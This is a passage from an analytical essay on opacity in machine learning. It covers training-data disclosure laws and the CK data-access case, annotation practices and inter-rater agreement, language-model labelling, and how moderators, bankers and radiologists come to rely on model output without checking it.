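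In two legal disputes, companies pleaded secrecy rather than complexity. Dun & Bradstreet said that its method was a trade secret. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is fighting a Californian law on disclosing training data, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. Orr adds that copyright lawsuits have given developers another reason to say little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a commentary on companies that had not published the summaries required in Europe, speculates about commercial motives: the companies may have been playing for time, or may not have wanted to admit that they all train on much the same public data.

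Companies clearly withhold things they know. It is much less clear that they present this secrecy as a technical limit, at least when a court is asking. They may do so more in interviews and advertising, where nobody holds them to the reasons they give. One way to tell secrecy from a technical limit is to ask whether somebody at the company could look up the answer. Somebody could look up how much computing power a training run used, but not why the model called a particular tweet hateful. Whether billions of web pages include a certain person's medical history falls in between, because the company could perhaps search for it but may never have tried.

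### How much companies disclose

Wan and colleagues' average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

| Companies | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The fall since 2024 seems partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses rewritten indicators, several of them harder to satisfy, and scores some secretive companies for the first time. A harder test should lower every company's score somewhat, but it does not easily explain why Amazon lost 2 points while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

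Some of the difference comes from who prepared the reports. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but for 2025 the team had to compile the information on six companies, including Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. However, Anthropic was also among the six, and its score fell by only 5 points.

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. This undermines the scores, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the developers kept the test data out of training.

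A Californian law in effect since 1 January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings. Orr describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad types: publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A novelist could not tell from it whether her books were included. In March 2026 a federal court in California ruled against xAI's challenge to the law, and by late October xAI was appealing.

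The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training data. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the European Commission published the template for this summary on 24 July 2025, and the template seems to offer "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". The duty took effect for new models that August, and enforcement began a year later.

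Compliance has been patchy. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the summaries its researchers found were often vague, incomplete or hard to access, and that they found none for 46 models. They call this count preliminary and ask readers to send in any summaries they missed. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by the same researchers, describes the rules as part of a wider conflict in which copyright holders want better payment and more control, while developers want to remain free to gather data.

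Orr doubts that more detail would solve the problem. A list of contents shows readers what a developer put into a dataset but not why, and without the reasons they will struggle to contest the choice. People build datasets by trial and error, then write up the process as a neat series of steps, which hides the fact that they could have decided differently. Something similar happened to TRF when scientists stopped mentioning who had established its structure and how. On Orr's argument, a disclosure can itself encourage readers to take a dataset for granted. That seems right for a researcher deciding whether to trust the data, but it is less convincing for the novelist, who mainly wants to know whether her books are on the list.

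### What CK won

CK's case shows how far the law can make a company explain itself. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The company challenged the order and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing. She took the city to court. The Vienna court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her, including a score, made her look like an excellent customer, while the assessment that lost her the phone contract had evidently been unfavourable.

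The Vienna court sent questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 27 February 2025. The judges held that, under the EU's data protection regulation, a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Disclosure therefore does not satisfy the right unless the person can understand it, and the technical opacity of complex operations does not excuse a company from explaining them.

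They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A company can do this even with a model that nobody understands. It changes one item, such as her address, runs the model again and reports the new result. But the customer has to trust the company to report honestly, and CK had little reason to.

The ruling still protects trade secrets, but the company no longer makes the final decision about what to withhold. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The judges also ruled against an Austrian provision that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the right to access must be weighed against secrecy case by case.

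All this helps only people who have been subject to a significant, fully automated decision, not a researcher who wants to know how somebody labelled a dataset. More than five years after CK had first won, the judges ruled on what the regulation means and left the Vienna court to work out what she should receive.

### What interpretability research can show

Interpretability researchers study what remains hard to understand about a model after it has been disclosed. They can sometimes find a pattern inside a model that corresponds to a recognisable subject, and test it by strengthening the pattern and watching the output. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then started mentioning the bridge in conversations about other things.

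This is more control than Salvaggio allows when he calls today's models uneditable, but it is far from a full explanation of how a large model gets from a question to an answer. In 2026, Longo and Kudina still describe machine learning as working in more dimensions than human intuition can handle, and they consider this a condition of its usefulness rather than a flaw that someone will fix.

Even a full explanation of how a model works would leave some questions unanswered. Suppose researchers proved that a classifier flags tweets because they contain "build the wall". They would then know what the model had learned from the labels, but not whether the labellers were right to call those tweets hateful. The discovery might well lead them to recheck the labels, but so could reading the false alarms, as Stappen and colleagues did without special tools. Winter and colleagues mention a simpler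 mistake, in which a developer reports the model's score on the training data instead of the test data. Studying the inside of the model would never reveal this, so someone has to check which data the score came from.

### Critics of opening the box

Several scholars think that trying to open black boxes is misguided. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2016, in Christin's summary, that we should stop thinking of algorithms as bounded technical objects that somebody needs to open. A system that flags hateful tweets includes labellers, guidelines, moderators and a company's policy as well as a model. Anyone who treats only the model as the black box will look for problems in its code and may never examine the labellers.

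Christin reports a related worry about audits, in which researchers feed inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. The anthropologist Nick Seaver objects that auditors who treat the inside as unknowable help establish the idea that the algorithm is a black box. Christin prefers spending time with the people who build and use these systems. Lee (2025), in *The practices and politics of machine learning*, also wants to move beyond the choice between opacity and transparency. He wants researchers to watch routine technical work, such as choosing which features of the world a model will take into account, because political choices enter unnoticed through such work. This is close to what Latour did at the Salk Institute, and it has the same drawback that somebody has to let the observer in. A company that will not publish a list of its data sources may also be unwilling to admit a sociologist.

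Longo and Kudina argue that anyone who looks for the political meaning of an algorithm inside its code makes a category mistake. They compare this to Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university. People can understand what is at stake without seeing the code. Their example is drivers who work out how to use Uber's surge pricing to their advantage.

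Paßmann and Boersma defend a similar kind of know-how, which they call practical transparency. They contrast it with formalised transparency, the attempt to learn more about what is in the box. Practical transparency is like the skill of a blind man who is so used to his stick that he feels the ground at its tip and no longer notices the stick, or of a woman who keeps the tall feather on her hat clear of doorways without measuring anything. They want researchers to have both skills with software, so that they rely on it where it is dependable and have a feel for where it isn't.

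They describe two researchers who used a program called Gephi to map Twitter data. The researchers could not say exactly how its algorithm had placed each point. They were willing to vouch for a gap of 20 centimetres between two points, but did not dare to say anything about a gap of 2 centimetres. In relational terms, they took some of the output for granted and kept the rest open to question, without looking inside the algorithm.

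This is a good description of competent use, but the skill takes practice. Uber drivers see prices change all day and can test their theories on the next shift, and researchers can run Gephi again with different settings. CK got only one refusal, so she couldn't develop a feel for the system, and neither can most people who apply for a loan or a flat. Longo and Kudina are right that publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will understand it, but that doesn't mean people can do without disclosure. A company that would rather publish nothing could use their argument to justify its secrecy.

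### When doubt has little to work with

CK's case also presents the most serious difficulty for the relational view. If opening a black box means no longer taking its output for granted, she opened this one as soon as she disputed the score. Yet years later she still did not know how the company had arrived at it. A critic could fairly say that this definition misses what matters, because the obstacle was Dun & Bradstreet's secrecy, not her own attitude.

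People who question a system can sometimes learn a good deal from its outputs, even when they can't inspect how it works. Christin describes how reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of offending again. They used freedom of information requests to get more than 10,000 defendants' files from Broward County in Florida, analysed them alongside the scores, and concluded that the program discriminated against African Americans. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial face analysis products on a new, more varied set of faces that they had put together. The products misclassified darker-skinned women significantly more often than any other group.

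But they needed many outputs and something to check them against. ProPublica had public records, which amounted to a partial disclosure by the county. Buolamwini and Gebru could test commercial products on faces they had chosen. CK had only her own score. The Vienna court's expert seems to have understood this problem and wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could have compared those scores with her own to check whether the company's explanation was true.

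A customer may suspect that a closed language model scored well on a benchmark because the test questions were in its training data, but cannot check without access to that data. The customer can instead test the model on new questions. If it does much worse on those, the suspicion was probably justified, unless the new questions are harder.

Audits can also leave the reason for a result unknown, though seeing inside the program might not settle the argument either. After ProPublica published its data, academics used it to propose different measures of fairness. They disagreed about what a fair score would be, and the program's source code could not have resolved that.

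The objection therefore shows that a change of attitude is not enough, but Geiger and colleagues do not claim that it is. They treat opening a box as only the start of an investigation, which can fail for lack of evidence. Their definition helps explain why nobody investigates something that would be easy to investigate, such as a public file of tweets. It explains little about how far an investigation will get, which depends on what the owner conceals and what anyone can understand.

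Unlike CK, the phone company presumably had scores for thousands of customers and knew which of them had paid their bills, so it could have tested the scores without knowing the secret formula. The test would have covered only people the company had accepted, because it could not know whether those it turned away would have paid.

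## How human judgements become accepted training data

A team that labels tweets as hateful has no equivalent of the phone company's record of unpaid bills, so it can only check one person's judgement against another's. Whether the labels can be trusted depends on how people made them.

Social scientists have long done this kind of labelling, which they call content analysis, and Geiger and colleagues describe its usual steps. A team defines its categories, trains people to apply them, has several people label the same items independently, measures how often they agree, and settles the disagreements. In machine learning, the team may then release the labels for others to reuse. Somebody makes a choice at each step, and people who later use the labels often don't know that there was a choice.

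### Deciding what counts

A team has to turn the concept it wants to measure (the construct) into a concrete rule for measuring it (the operationalisation). *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from American health care in which the construct was severity of illness and the rule used the cost of each patient's past care. But patients who struggle to get treatment have low costs, however ill they are. Because African American patients have historically had less access to care, the resulting classifier was biased against them. Someone who received those labels could check that every cost was recorded correctly without asking whether cost was a good measure of illness.

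The choice of categories also affects the result, even when nobody disputes the data. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth results from choices like these. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 per cent of the time. They then grouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, which was right 92 per cent of the time. Neither set of labels is the correct one, and planners choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide whether five types tell them enough. Anyone who sees only the two scores will probably conclude that the second model is better at classifying Martian terrain.

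Next the team writes instructions, which tell labellers what to do with doubtful cases. One set of guidelines for marking entities, such as people and places, in English text runs to 72 single-spaced pages. Instructions make labels more consistent, but they also make an item that could reasonably have been labelled either way look as certain as the rest. If the instructions mislead all the labellers in the same way, the labellers will agree, so nobody will notice the mistake.

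### Finding labellers and comparing them

The researchers may label the items themselves, or recruit students, specialists or crowdworkers. For ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became a standard test of image recognition, about 49,000 crowdworkers in 167 countries checked whether pictures showed a given thing. Users of the finished labels normally cannot tell who judged a picture, or whether that person knew what to look for.

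Specialists make mistakes too. Geiger and colleagues cite research that puts practising radiologists' error rate at about 3 to 5 per cent, and Högberg and colleagues note that the same radiologist may judge the same image differently on a second look. Crowdworkers can be much less consistent. One study of 17 crowdsourced datasets compared people's labels for positive or negative sentiment with the labels that the same people gave later. Their agreement with themselves did not exceed 0.8 in any dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

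To find out how much a label depends on the person who gave it, a team has at least two people label the same items independently. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items they label the same way, but this can make the labellers seem more consistent than they are.

| | Second labeller: hateful | Second labeller: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: hateful | 80 | 50 |
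| First labeller: not hateful | 50 | 820 |

They agree on 900 tweets, or 90 per cent. But each of them calls only 130 tweets hateful, so they would often agree even if they handed out labels at random in those proportions. Both would say "hateful" for 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7 per cent of the tweets, and both would say "not hateful" for 0.87 × 0.87, or about 75.7 per cent. That makes 77.4 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives credit only for agreement above that level:

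kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each labeller had called half the tweets hateful, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Some researchers see this sensitivity as a defect. Geiger and colleagues strongly advise against relying on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for their own lopsided data, because it can drop sharply when one answer is much more common than the others. For the hateful tweets, though, the lower figure seems the more useful warning. The labellers agreed on only 80 of the 180 tweets that at least one of them called hateful. A reader told only that the labellers agreed 90 per cent of the time has little reason to suspect this.

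### Settling disagreements

In the example, 100 tweets now have two different labels. The team might bring in a third labeller and take the majority label, let a senior colleague decide, or have the labellers talk until they agree. Whichever they choose, they will usually release a single label per tweet, as HatEval's organisers did, so the released data doesn't show the disagreement. Högberg and colleagues, drawing on work by the language researcher Barbara Plank, object that disagreement is often not a mistake, because people may hold different opinions or the item may be ambiguous, and that a vote hides this.

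Voting can also give the wrong answer when only one person has noticed a relevant detail. For a 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues labelled research papers, looking for up to 15 pieces of information in each. Most of their disagreements arose because some readers had spotted a detail that others had missed. They discussed disagreements instead of voting, and readers who had missed the detail usually changed their answers. Tweets are short, so labellers should miss less, but a majority could still outvote the one labeller who recognises an obscure slur.

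Some teams get rid of the difficult cases. ImageNet includes a picture only if enough workers agreed about it, so it presumably has too few of the pictures that people find hard. A popular mushroom dataset, based on a field guide, puts every mushroom of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class. This rule is sensible for deciding what to eat, but no record survives of which mushrooms were unknown. When a model classifies one of them as edible, its score therefore drops for an error that nobody can confirm.

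### Release and reuse

Geiger and colleagues found 141 papers that presented a new classifier. The researchers had used human labels from an existing dataset in 41 per cent of these papers, and had clearly made their own in only 27 per cent. People who reuse labels inherit all the earlier decisions behind them, including any undocumented ones. Högberg and colleagues give an example in which undocumented processing had made a set of public MRI scans easier to work with than new ones. A model's performance fell by 47 per cent when researchers applied it to newly collected scans.

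A model's test score can mislead because the test labels usually contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. Suppose 10 per cent of the labels in each set are wrong. A model that learned to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100 per cent on the test set but classify only 90 per cent of the tweets correctly.

Another model classifies 95 per cent of the tweets correctly, and its errors are independent of the labellers' errors. It matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), since with only two possible labels, two wrong answers must be the same. It therefore scores 86 per cent, 14 points below the less accurate model.

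The example is extreme, because no real model copies every mistake. It also requires the labellers' mistakes to follow a pattern, since a model can't learn to reproduce random ones. If the mistakes are random, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time scores 86 per cent and one that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 82, so the better model stays ahead. But if the labellers always miss the same slur, for example, a model can score higher by missing it too. To know whether its ranking of two models is sound, a team therefore has to know what kind of mistakes its labellers made, which it can't learn from the scores.

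### What researchers report

Three audits show how much a reader can learn about this procedure. The earliest, a 2020 survey by Geiger and colleagues, covered 164 papers on tweet classifiers, mostly from an open repository of preprints and published articles. Five students labelled each paper separately and discussed disagreements with the team leader every week, and at least two team members later re-examined every paper. In 74 of the papers, researchers had obtained new human labels. Eleven of those teams had used crowdworkers, and none mentioned paying them.

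In 2021 Geiger led a mostly new team that drew 200 papers at random from nearly 26,000 in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. At least four people read each paper. The team found 45 papers with new human labels, but the researchers reported having several people label each item in only six of those. In 39 papers, the researchers did not make clear whether people had produced the labels, although Geiger's team judged from the context that people had.

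The largest audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026), covered 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. A single paper may describe several labelling tasks with different people and instructions, so the researchers counted tasks and found 2,667. They used a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to read the papers and fill in 26 categories for each task.

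| Reported by the researchers | Tweet classifiers (2020 audit) | All disciplines (2021 audit) | Language processing (2026 audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the labellers were | 76% | 58% | 90% |
| Instructions | 43% mention definitions or examples | 47% mention definitions or examples | 34% release the guidelines |
| Training for labellers | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| Several labellers for at least some items | 50% | 13% | no comparable figure |
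| A link to the labels | 11% | 11% | not recorded |

The 90 per cent in the top row doesn't show that researchers in general have improved, because most of the conferences in the 2026 audit are run by the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose papers already had the most complete information in the 2020 audit. Within the 2026 audit, however, reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after 2022.

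Researchers usually reported who the labellers were and how many items they labelled (86 per cent), but seldom whether anyone had trained them. In only 24 per cent of tasks did they report how well the labellers knew the language they were judging. Reporting was no more complete overall in studies of hate speech, bias or humour, where a labeller's background could easily change the answer. Researchers also reported less when they collected human judgements to evaluate a model than when they were building a dataset, although a paper's main claim may depend on such an evaluation.

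### The language model behind the largest audit

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also had to trust a labeller. Twelve researchers, from professors to master's students, first labelled a small set of papers, with at least two people reading each. Before they discussed their answers, their average agreement was only 0.585 on alpha, a measure much like kappa that can handle more than two labellers and missing answers. They talked through their disagreements, called in a third person where necessary, and treated the agreed labels as correct. They then tested six language models against these labels, and Gemini came closest, with an alpha of 0.606.

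The two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the model beat the people. The people's figure measures how well individuals agreed with each other, while the model's measures how well it agreed with answers that people had already argued over and corrected. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also compared the model with the individual answers from before the discussions, and got an alpha of 0.602. Here the model's answers matched exactly 74.8 per cent of the time, while people's answers matched each other 79.2 per cent of the time.

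The model's small lead in the averages also comes from a single category, the labellers' country of origin. Almost no paper mentions it, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves call the agreement figure for it unstable. Without that category, the averages are 0.61 for people and 0.60 for the model. So the model seems about as consistent as people, who are not very consistent at this task.

Agreement was also poor on one of the questions that matter most here, who did the labelling. Alpha was 0.384 for the model and 0.518 for the people. This need not make the 90 per cent figure much less reliable, because a model that mistakes hired students for the researchers themselves is still right that the researchers reported something. The figure for labellers' expertise, 86.5 per cent, looks less reliable. One of the permitted answers is that the task needs no special knowledge, and if the audit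 counts that as reporting, researchers could get credit without having mentioned expertise.

The test papers were also easier than the ones the model went on to label. The team started with 61 papers and dropped 20, either because readers could not settle how many labelling tasks a paper contained or because it had more than three hard ones. Nobody knows how accurately the model labels such papers, and the main collection probably includes many of them. The mix of subjects also differed, with papers on generating open-ended text making up 44 per cent of the main collection but only 10 per cent of the test set.

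Errors could push the results either way. Kunilovskaya and colleagues told the model to treat missing information as unreported, so any detail it overlooked would make reporting look worse than it was. They also found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which could make reporting look better, because researchers who mention their labelling there probably describe it more fully than others do. They ask readers to take the results as broad patterns, not as verdicts on individual papers. Large gaps, such as 90 per cent for who labelled against 19 per cent for training, would remain even if there were many errors, but a difference of a few points might not.

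### What silence can show

Researchers whose papers appear in these audits could fairly object that they may have done things their papers don't report. Pay is the clearest example, since none of the eleven teams mentioned it, yet crowdworkers on commercial platforms seldom work for free. Geiger and colleagues add that researchers in a field with firm, shared standards may follow them so routinely that they don't report doing so. Some of the papers they read on classifying land from aerial photographs explained in detail which established scheme was used but never mentioned who had applied it. Conference papers also gave less information than journal articles, perhaps partly because of their length.

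Kunilovskaya and colleagues accept the point and do not treat missing information as evidence that the work was not done. In the 2021 audit, 42 per cent of teams did not identify their labellers, but this figure does not show how many teams labelled their data carelessly.

However, missing information is more suggestive on some matters than on others. A team that measured agreement between labellers and got a good figure has good reason to report it. In the 2020 audit, only three of the 74 teams stated that a single person had labelled each item, while 34 gave no information. Geiger and colleagues think it quite likely that most of the 34 also didn't have more than one person label each item, since researchers rarely report what they did not do. This is a reasonable guess, but only the researchers could confirm it.

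Geiger's second team had an average alpha of just 0.356 before discussion. The team admits that it, too, was tempted to leave such figures out because they would make readers trust the study less, but it published them along with its reasons for thinking alpha unsuitable.

The objection also doesn't solve the reader's problem. Even if every silent team labelled very carefully, someone who wants to use the labels can't tell those teams from careless ones. She can write to the researchers, check a sample herself, or go ahead without knowing, which means either taking the labels for granted or suspending disbelief.

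### Datasheets and checklists

Several groups have proposed standard documents to accompany a dataset. The best known is the datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer set questions about its purpose, how they collected it, and what people should not use it for. Others have suggested "data statements", "nutrition labels" and a "bill of materials". Högberg and colleagues want makers to also explain which other choices they could have made and how those might have changed the results. For the mushroom dataset, this explanation could have been one sentence and a list of the unknown species.

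There is only weak evidence that such requirements change what people report. In 2022 the language-processing conferences introduced a checklist asking authors about their data and labelling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting that year. Reporting had already been improving, and the improvement then slowed. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, perhaps helped by a similar checklist from another conference the year before. No comparable group of conferences went without a checklist, so it is hard to say what would have happened without one.

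Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that authors fill in these checklists themselves and reviewers rarely verify the answers. The team read 284 recent papers in which people had judged long texts written by language models, and only about half included the guidelines the judges had worked from. A researcher who voluntarily discloses more than her competitors gives critics more to attack, so Geiger and colleagues think journals, funders and professional societies will have to make the change together.

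### A benchmark that its users doubt

A well-documented ground truth can still be doubtful, and people may rely on it knowing that. For *Groundwork for AI*, Jaton (2023) interviewed 12 specialists who took part in TESLA, a project to build a benchmark for cancer research. Tumours often carry mutations that produce neoantigens, protein fragments that healthy cells lack. Some experimental treatments direct a patient's immune cells against neoantigens. Only certain neoantigens provoke an immune response, and researchers use algorithms to predict which ones. Before TESLA, each group assessed its algorithm by its own standards, and one biostatistician told Jaton that everybody's own algorithm naturally came out ahead.

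The organisers gave genetic data from nine patients to 28 teams and asked for ranked lists of likely neoantigens. Three teams missed the deadline. Of the rest, some proposed 50 candidates and some as many as 100,000, far more than anyone could afford to test. The organisers therefore narrowed the lists to 608 candidates by taking each team's top five where possible, plus those that appeared most often in the teams' top 50. Two kinds of laboratory test, which took about six months and cost between $5 million and $10 million, confirmed 37 of them. Other groups now test whether their algorithms can find these 37 true neoantigens.

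Some participants complained that promising candidates had not been selected because too few other teams had proposed them. A fragment could enter the benchmark as a true neoantigen only if existing algorithms already ranked it highly, so the benchmark may favour new algorithms that resemble the existing ones.

Immunologists began to question the tests soon after the project released its data in November 2020. The tests measured whether immune cells already present in a patient's blood or tumour reacted to a candidate neoantigen. In advanced cancer those cells often work badly, so the tests could miss neoantigens that a treatment might exploit. A participant also told Jaton that a candidate that does provoke a reaction is not necessarily a good target for treatment. The participant's group still kept using the benchmark, because there was no other large one. Making a new one would have meant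 repeating the expensive laboratory work, and there was no agreed test that addressed the new doubts.

Chemists accepted the formula for TRF because nobody had any objections left. TESLA's users still have objections to it but use it anyway, which is closer to suspending disbelief than to black-boxing. People less involved with the benchmark, such as a company that buys an algorithm because it scored well, may well take it for granted. Jaton worries that the benchmark's usefulness could encourage researchers to play down findings that threaten it, though he raises this as a question and reports no instance of it.

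Other developers of medical AI also seem to assess their ground truths before accepting them. Högberg (2025), in *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, interviewed 15 researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. The researchers valued datasets differently depending on the quality of the experts' judgements, on technical and temporal qualities, and on whether the labels came from humans. Högberg and colleagues later described "ground truth" as a "black-box term" because it covers many separate decisions. The interviews suggest that the people who make those decisions are often aware of them, and that the term is a black box mainly for people who come to the data later.

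Högberg and colleagues recommend making several ground truths for the same task and comparing a model's results on each. Researchers have done something like this for ImageNet. They collected new test pictures from the same source and found that changing how they selected the pictures could greatly alter models' accuracy. The advice is much harder to follow when 37 confirmed answers cost at least $5 million than it is for photographs, which are cheap to label.

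### When a language model does the labelling

Cost is another reason to replace human labellers with a language model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that their 12 researchers' working time on 72 tasks cost about €6,300, or nearly €90 a task. Running Gemini on the other 2,667 tasks cost €8,300, or about €3 a task. The human figure includes double reading and long discussions, which were not part of the Gemini run.

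Researchers are making a similar substitution when they judge the quality of generated text. Mei and colleagues screened 9,172 language-processing papers from 2023 to 2025 for those about generating long texts, such as summaries and dialogue. The following shares come from their counts.

| Year | Papers on generating long texts | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
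| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The number of papers using human evaluation nearly doubled, but the field grew so fast that their share fell by a third in a year. Over the same period, evaluation by language models appears to have become more common. Three language models produced these counts by voting on whether each paper qualified. Mei and colleagues checked 50 papers that the models had classified as lacking human evaluation and found it in three, too few to account for the fall.

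Many training sets may now have labels from a model, but the two audits from 2026 can't be used to estimate how many, because both teams were looking for human judgements.

Labelling data with a model also removes a common reason to question the labels. When two people label the same tweets, their disagreements show where the instructions are vague or the tweets ambiguous. A single model gives each tweet one label, and running it again shows only whether it gives the same label. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want researchers who label with a model to report the exact version, the prompt, the settings, and how they checked the results, much as researchers should describe human labellers.

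The invented model that scored 100 per cent by copying mistakes also becomes more plausible if a team has one language model label both its training tweets and its test tweets. The language model's mistakes will probably follow a pattern that a classifier can learn, and the classifier will then score higher for repeating them. A test set labelled by people would reveal some of these mistakes, unless the people make the same ones or simply approve the model's suggestions. In the 2026 audit, people labelled one task for every 37 that the model labelled alone, so a mistake in the human sample could affect the results far more than it would if people had labelled everything.

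Language models also reflect earlier human judgements. Högberg and colleagues describe how OpenAI's researchers trained a version of GPT-3, one of the company's early language models, on the preferences of about 40 contractors. The researchers warned that these contractors clearly did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. A team that uses such a model to label its tweets may be relying on the preferences of people it did not recruit, who followed instructions it has never read.

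## When people at work rely on a model's output without checking it

After a team trains its classifier for hateful tweets, other people start using it, and most of them had no part in choosing the labels. Suppose one of them is a moderator at a social media company who gets a list of 1,000 flagged tweets every morning. At first she reads each tweet before removing it, and she agrees with the first fifty flags. But reading all 1,000 at half a minute each would take more than eight hours, so she begins to read one in ten, and later only the ones whose authors complain. Her manager reports the weekly number of flagged tweets as the amount of hate speech on the site, and a colleague uses that figure to judge whether a new policy is working.

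By this point someone else is relying on the model's output to do their own task, and nobody is asking whether the tweets are hateful. People stopped checking without ever deciding to, because each check took half a minute and every one that found nothing made the next seem less worthwhile. The chemists at the Salk Institute would have had to dispute fifty years of physics to contest a mass spectrum. The moderator can check an output with little effort, but she would have to do so a thousand times a day. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier experiments showing that people rely on an AI system more when checking its output takes more effort.

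Fifty correct answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the model is wrong on 2 per cent of the tweets it flags, a run of fifty will contain no mistakes about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). She also can't learn from her early checks how the model will handle a slur that people start using next spring, or whether it has missed other hateful tweets.

### How this differs from automation bias and trust

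Psychologists use the term automation bias for a tendency to give automated advice too much weight. They usually measure it by counting how often people follow wrong advice or miss a problem because no alarm went off. To count these errors, the experimenter has to know the right answer.

People can routinely rely on a model's output without making mistakes. If the moderator removes a hundred tweets without reading them, she has taken the output for granted, even if all of them are hateful. People can also make mistakes when they do check. A doctor may think hard about a shadow that a program has marked and wrongly conclude that the program was right. An experimenter could count that as automation bias, though the doctor took nothing for granted. So the error rate doesn't show whether people are checking.

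People's stated trust in a model's output doesn't establish whether they check it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Only 11 per cent called the results of generative AI very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time, which could include both people who check every answer and people who check one a month.

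In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried a system that helps researchers review scientific literature, and 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected to save more time tended to trust the system more, though the correlation was weak (0.30). None of the 63 had completed a full review with the system, so the ratings are not evidence of what they would do after months of use.

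### Bankers who checked the analysis but not the algorithm

For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years studying how four groups in an investment bank used software that structures and processes financial data. All four had ways to confirm that an analysis was trustworthy, but they divided the work differently.

In groups where junior bankers assembled the data and ran the analysis but only senior bankers interpreted it, both juniors and seniors routinely took the software's algorithms for granted. In other groups, the juniors also interpreted the results, and the seniors gave them feedback on their reasoning and choices. Bankers in these groups were conscious of the algorithms and understood how they could affect a result.

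A likely reason is that each side could assume the other had dealt with the question, because the juniors ran the analyses and the seniors had to explain what the results meant. Anthony found that this division of work affected the analyses themselves and held back the juniors' expertise and careers.

Anthony defines black boxing as trusting a tool without understanding how it works. Geiger and colleagues' relational definition is wider because it includes tools that people understand perfectly but still take for granted. The bankers in Anthony's study did check their work. But a person can confirm that a valuation looks reasonable without ever wondering about the formula behind it, and so question the analysis but not the algorithm. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked in the opposite order. They started with what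 the AI tool had done, and didn't ask whether the result made sense until something looked off.

### Three radiology departments

Doctors have more reason than most people to check a model's output. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. They observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months, starting in January 2019, and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments each had an AI tool that had good published results but gave no reasons for its answers. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's answer, and the two differed more often than not.

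| Department | The tool's output | What radiologists usually did when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on a CT scan | Examined the marked spot again, and regularly changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Shapes on a mammogram | Glanced at the marked area and dismissed it |
| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their own answer |

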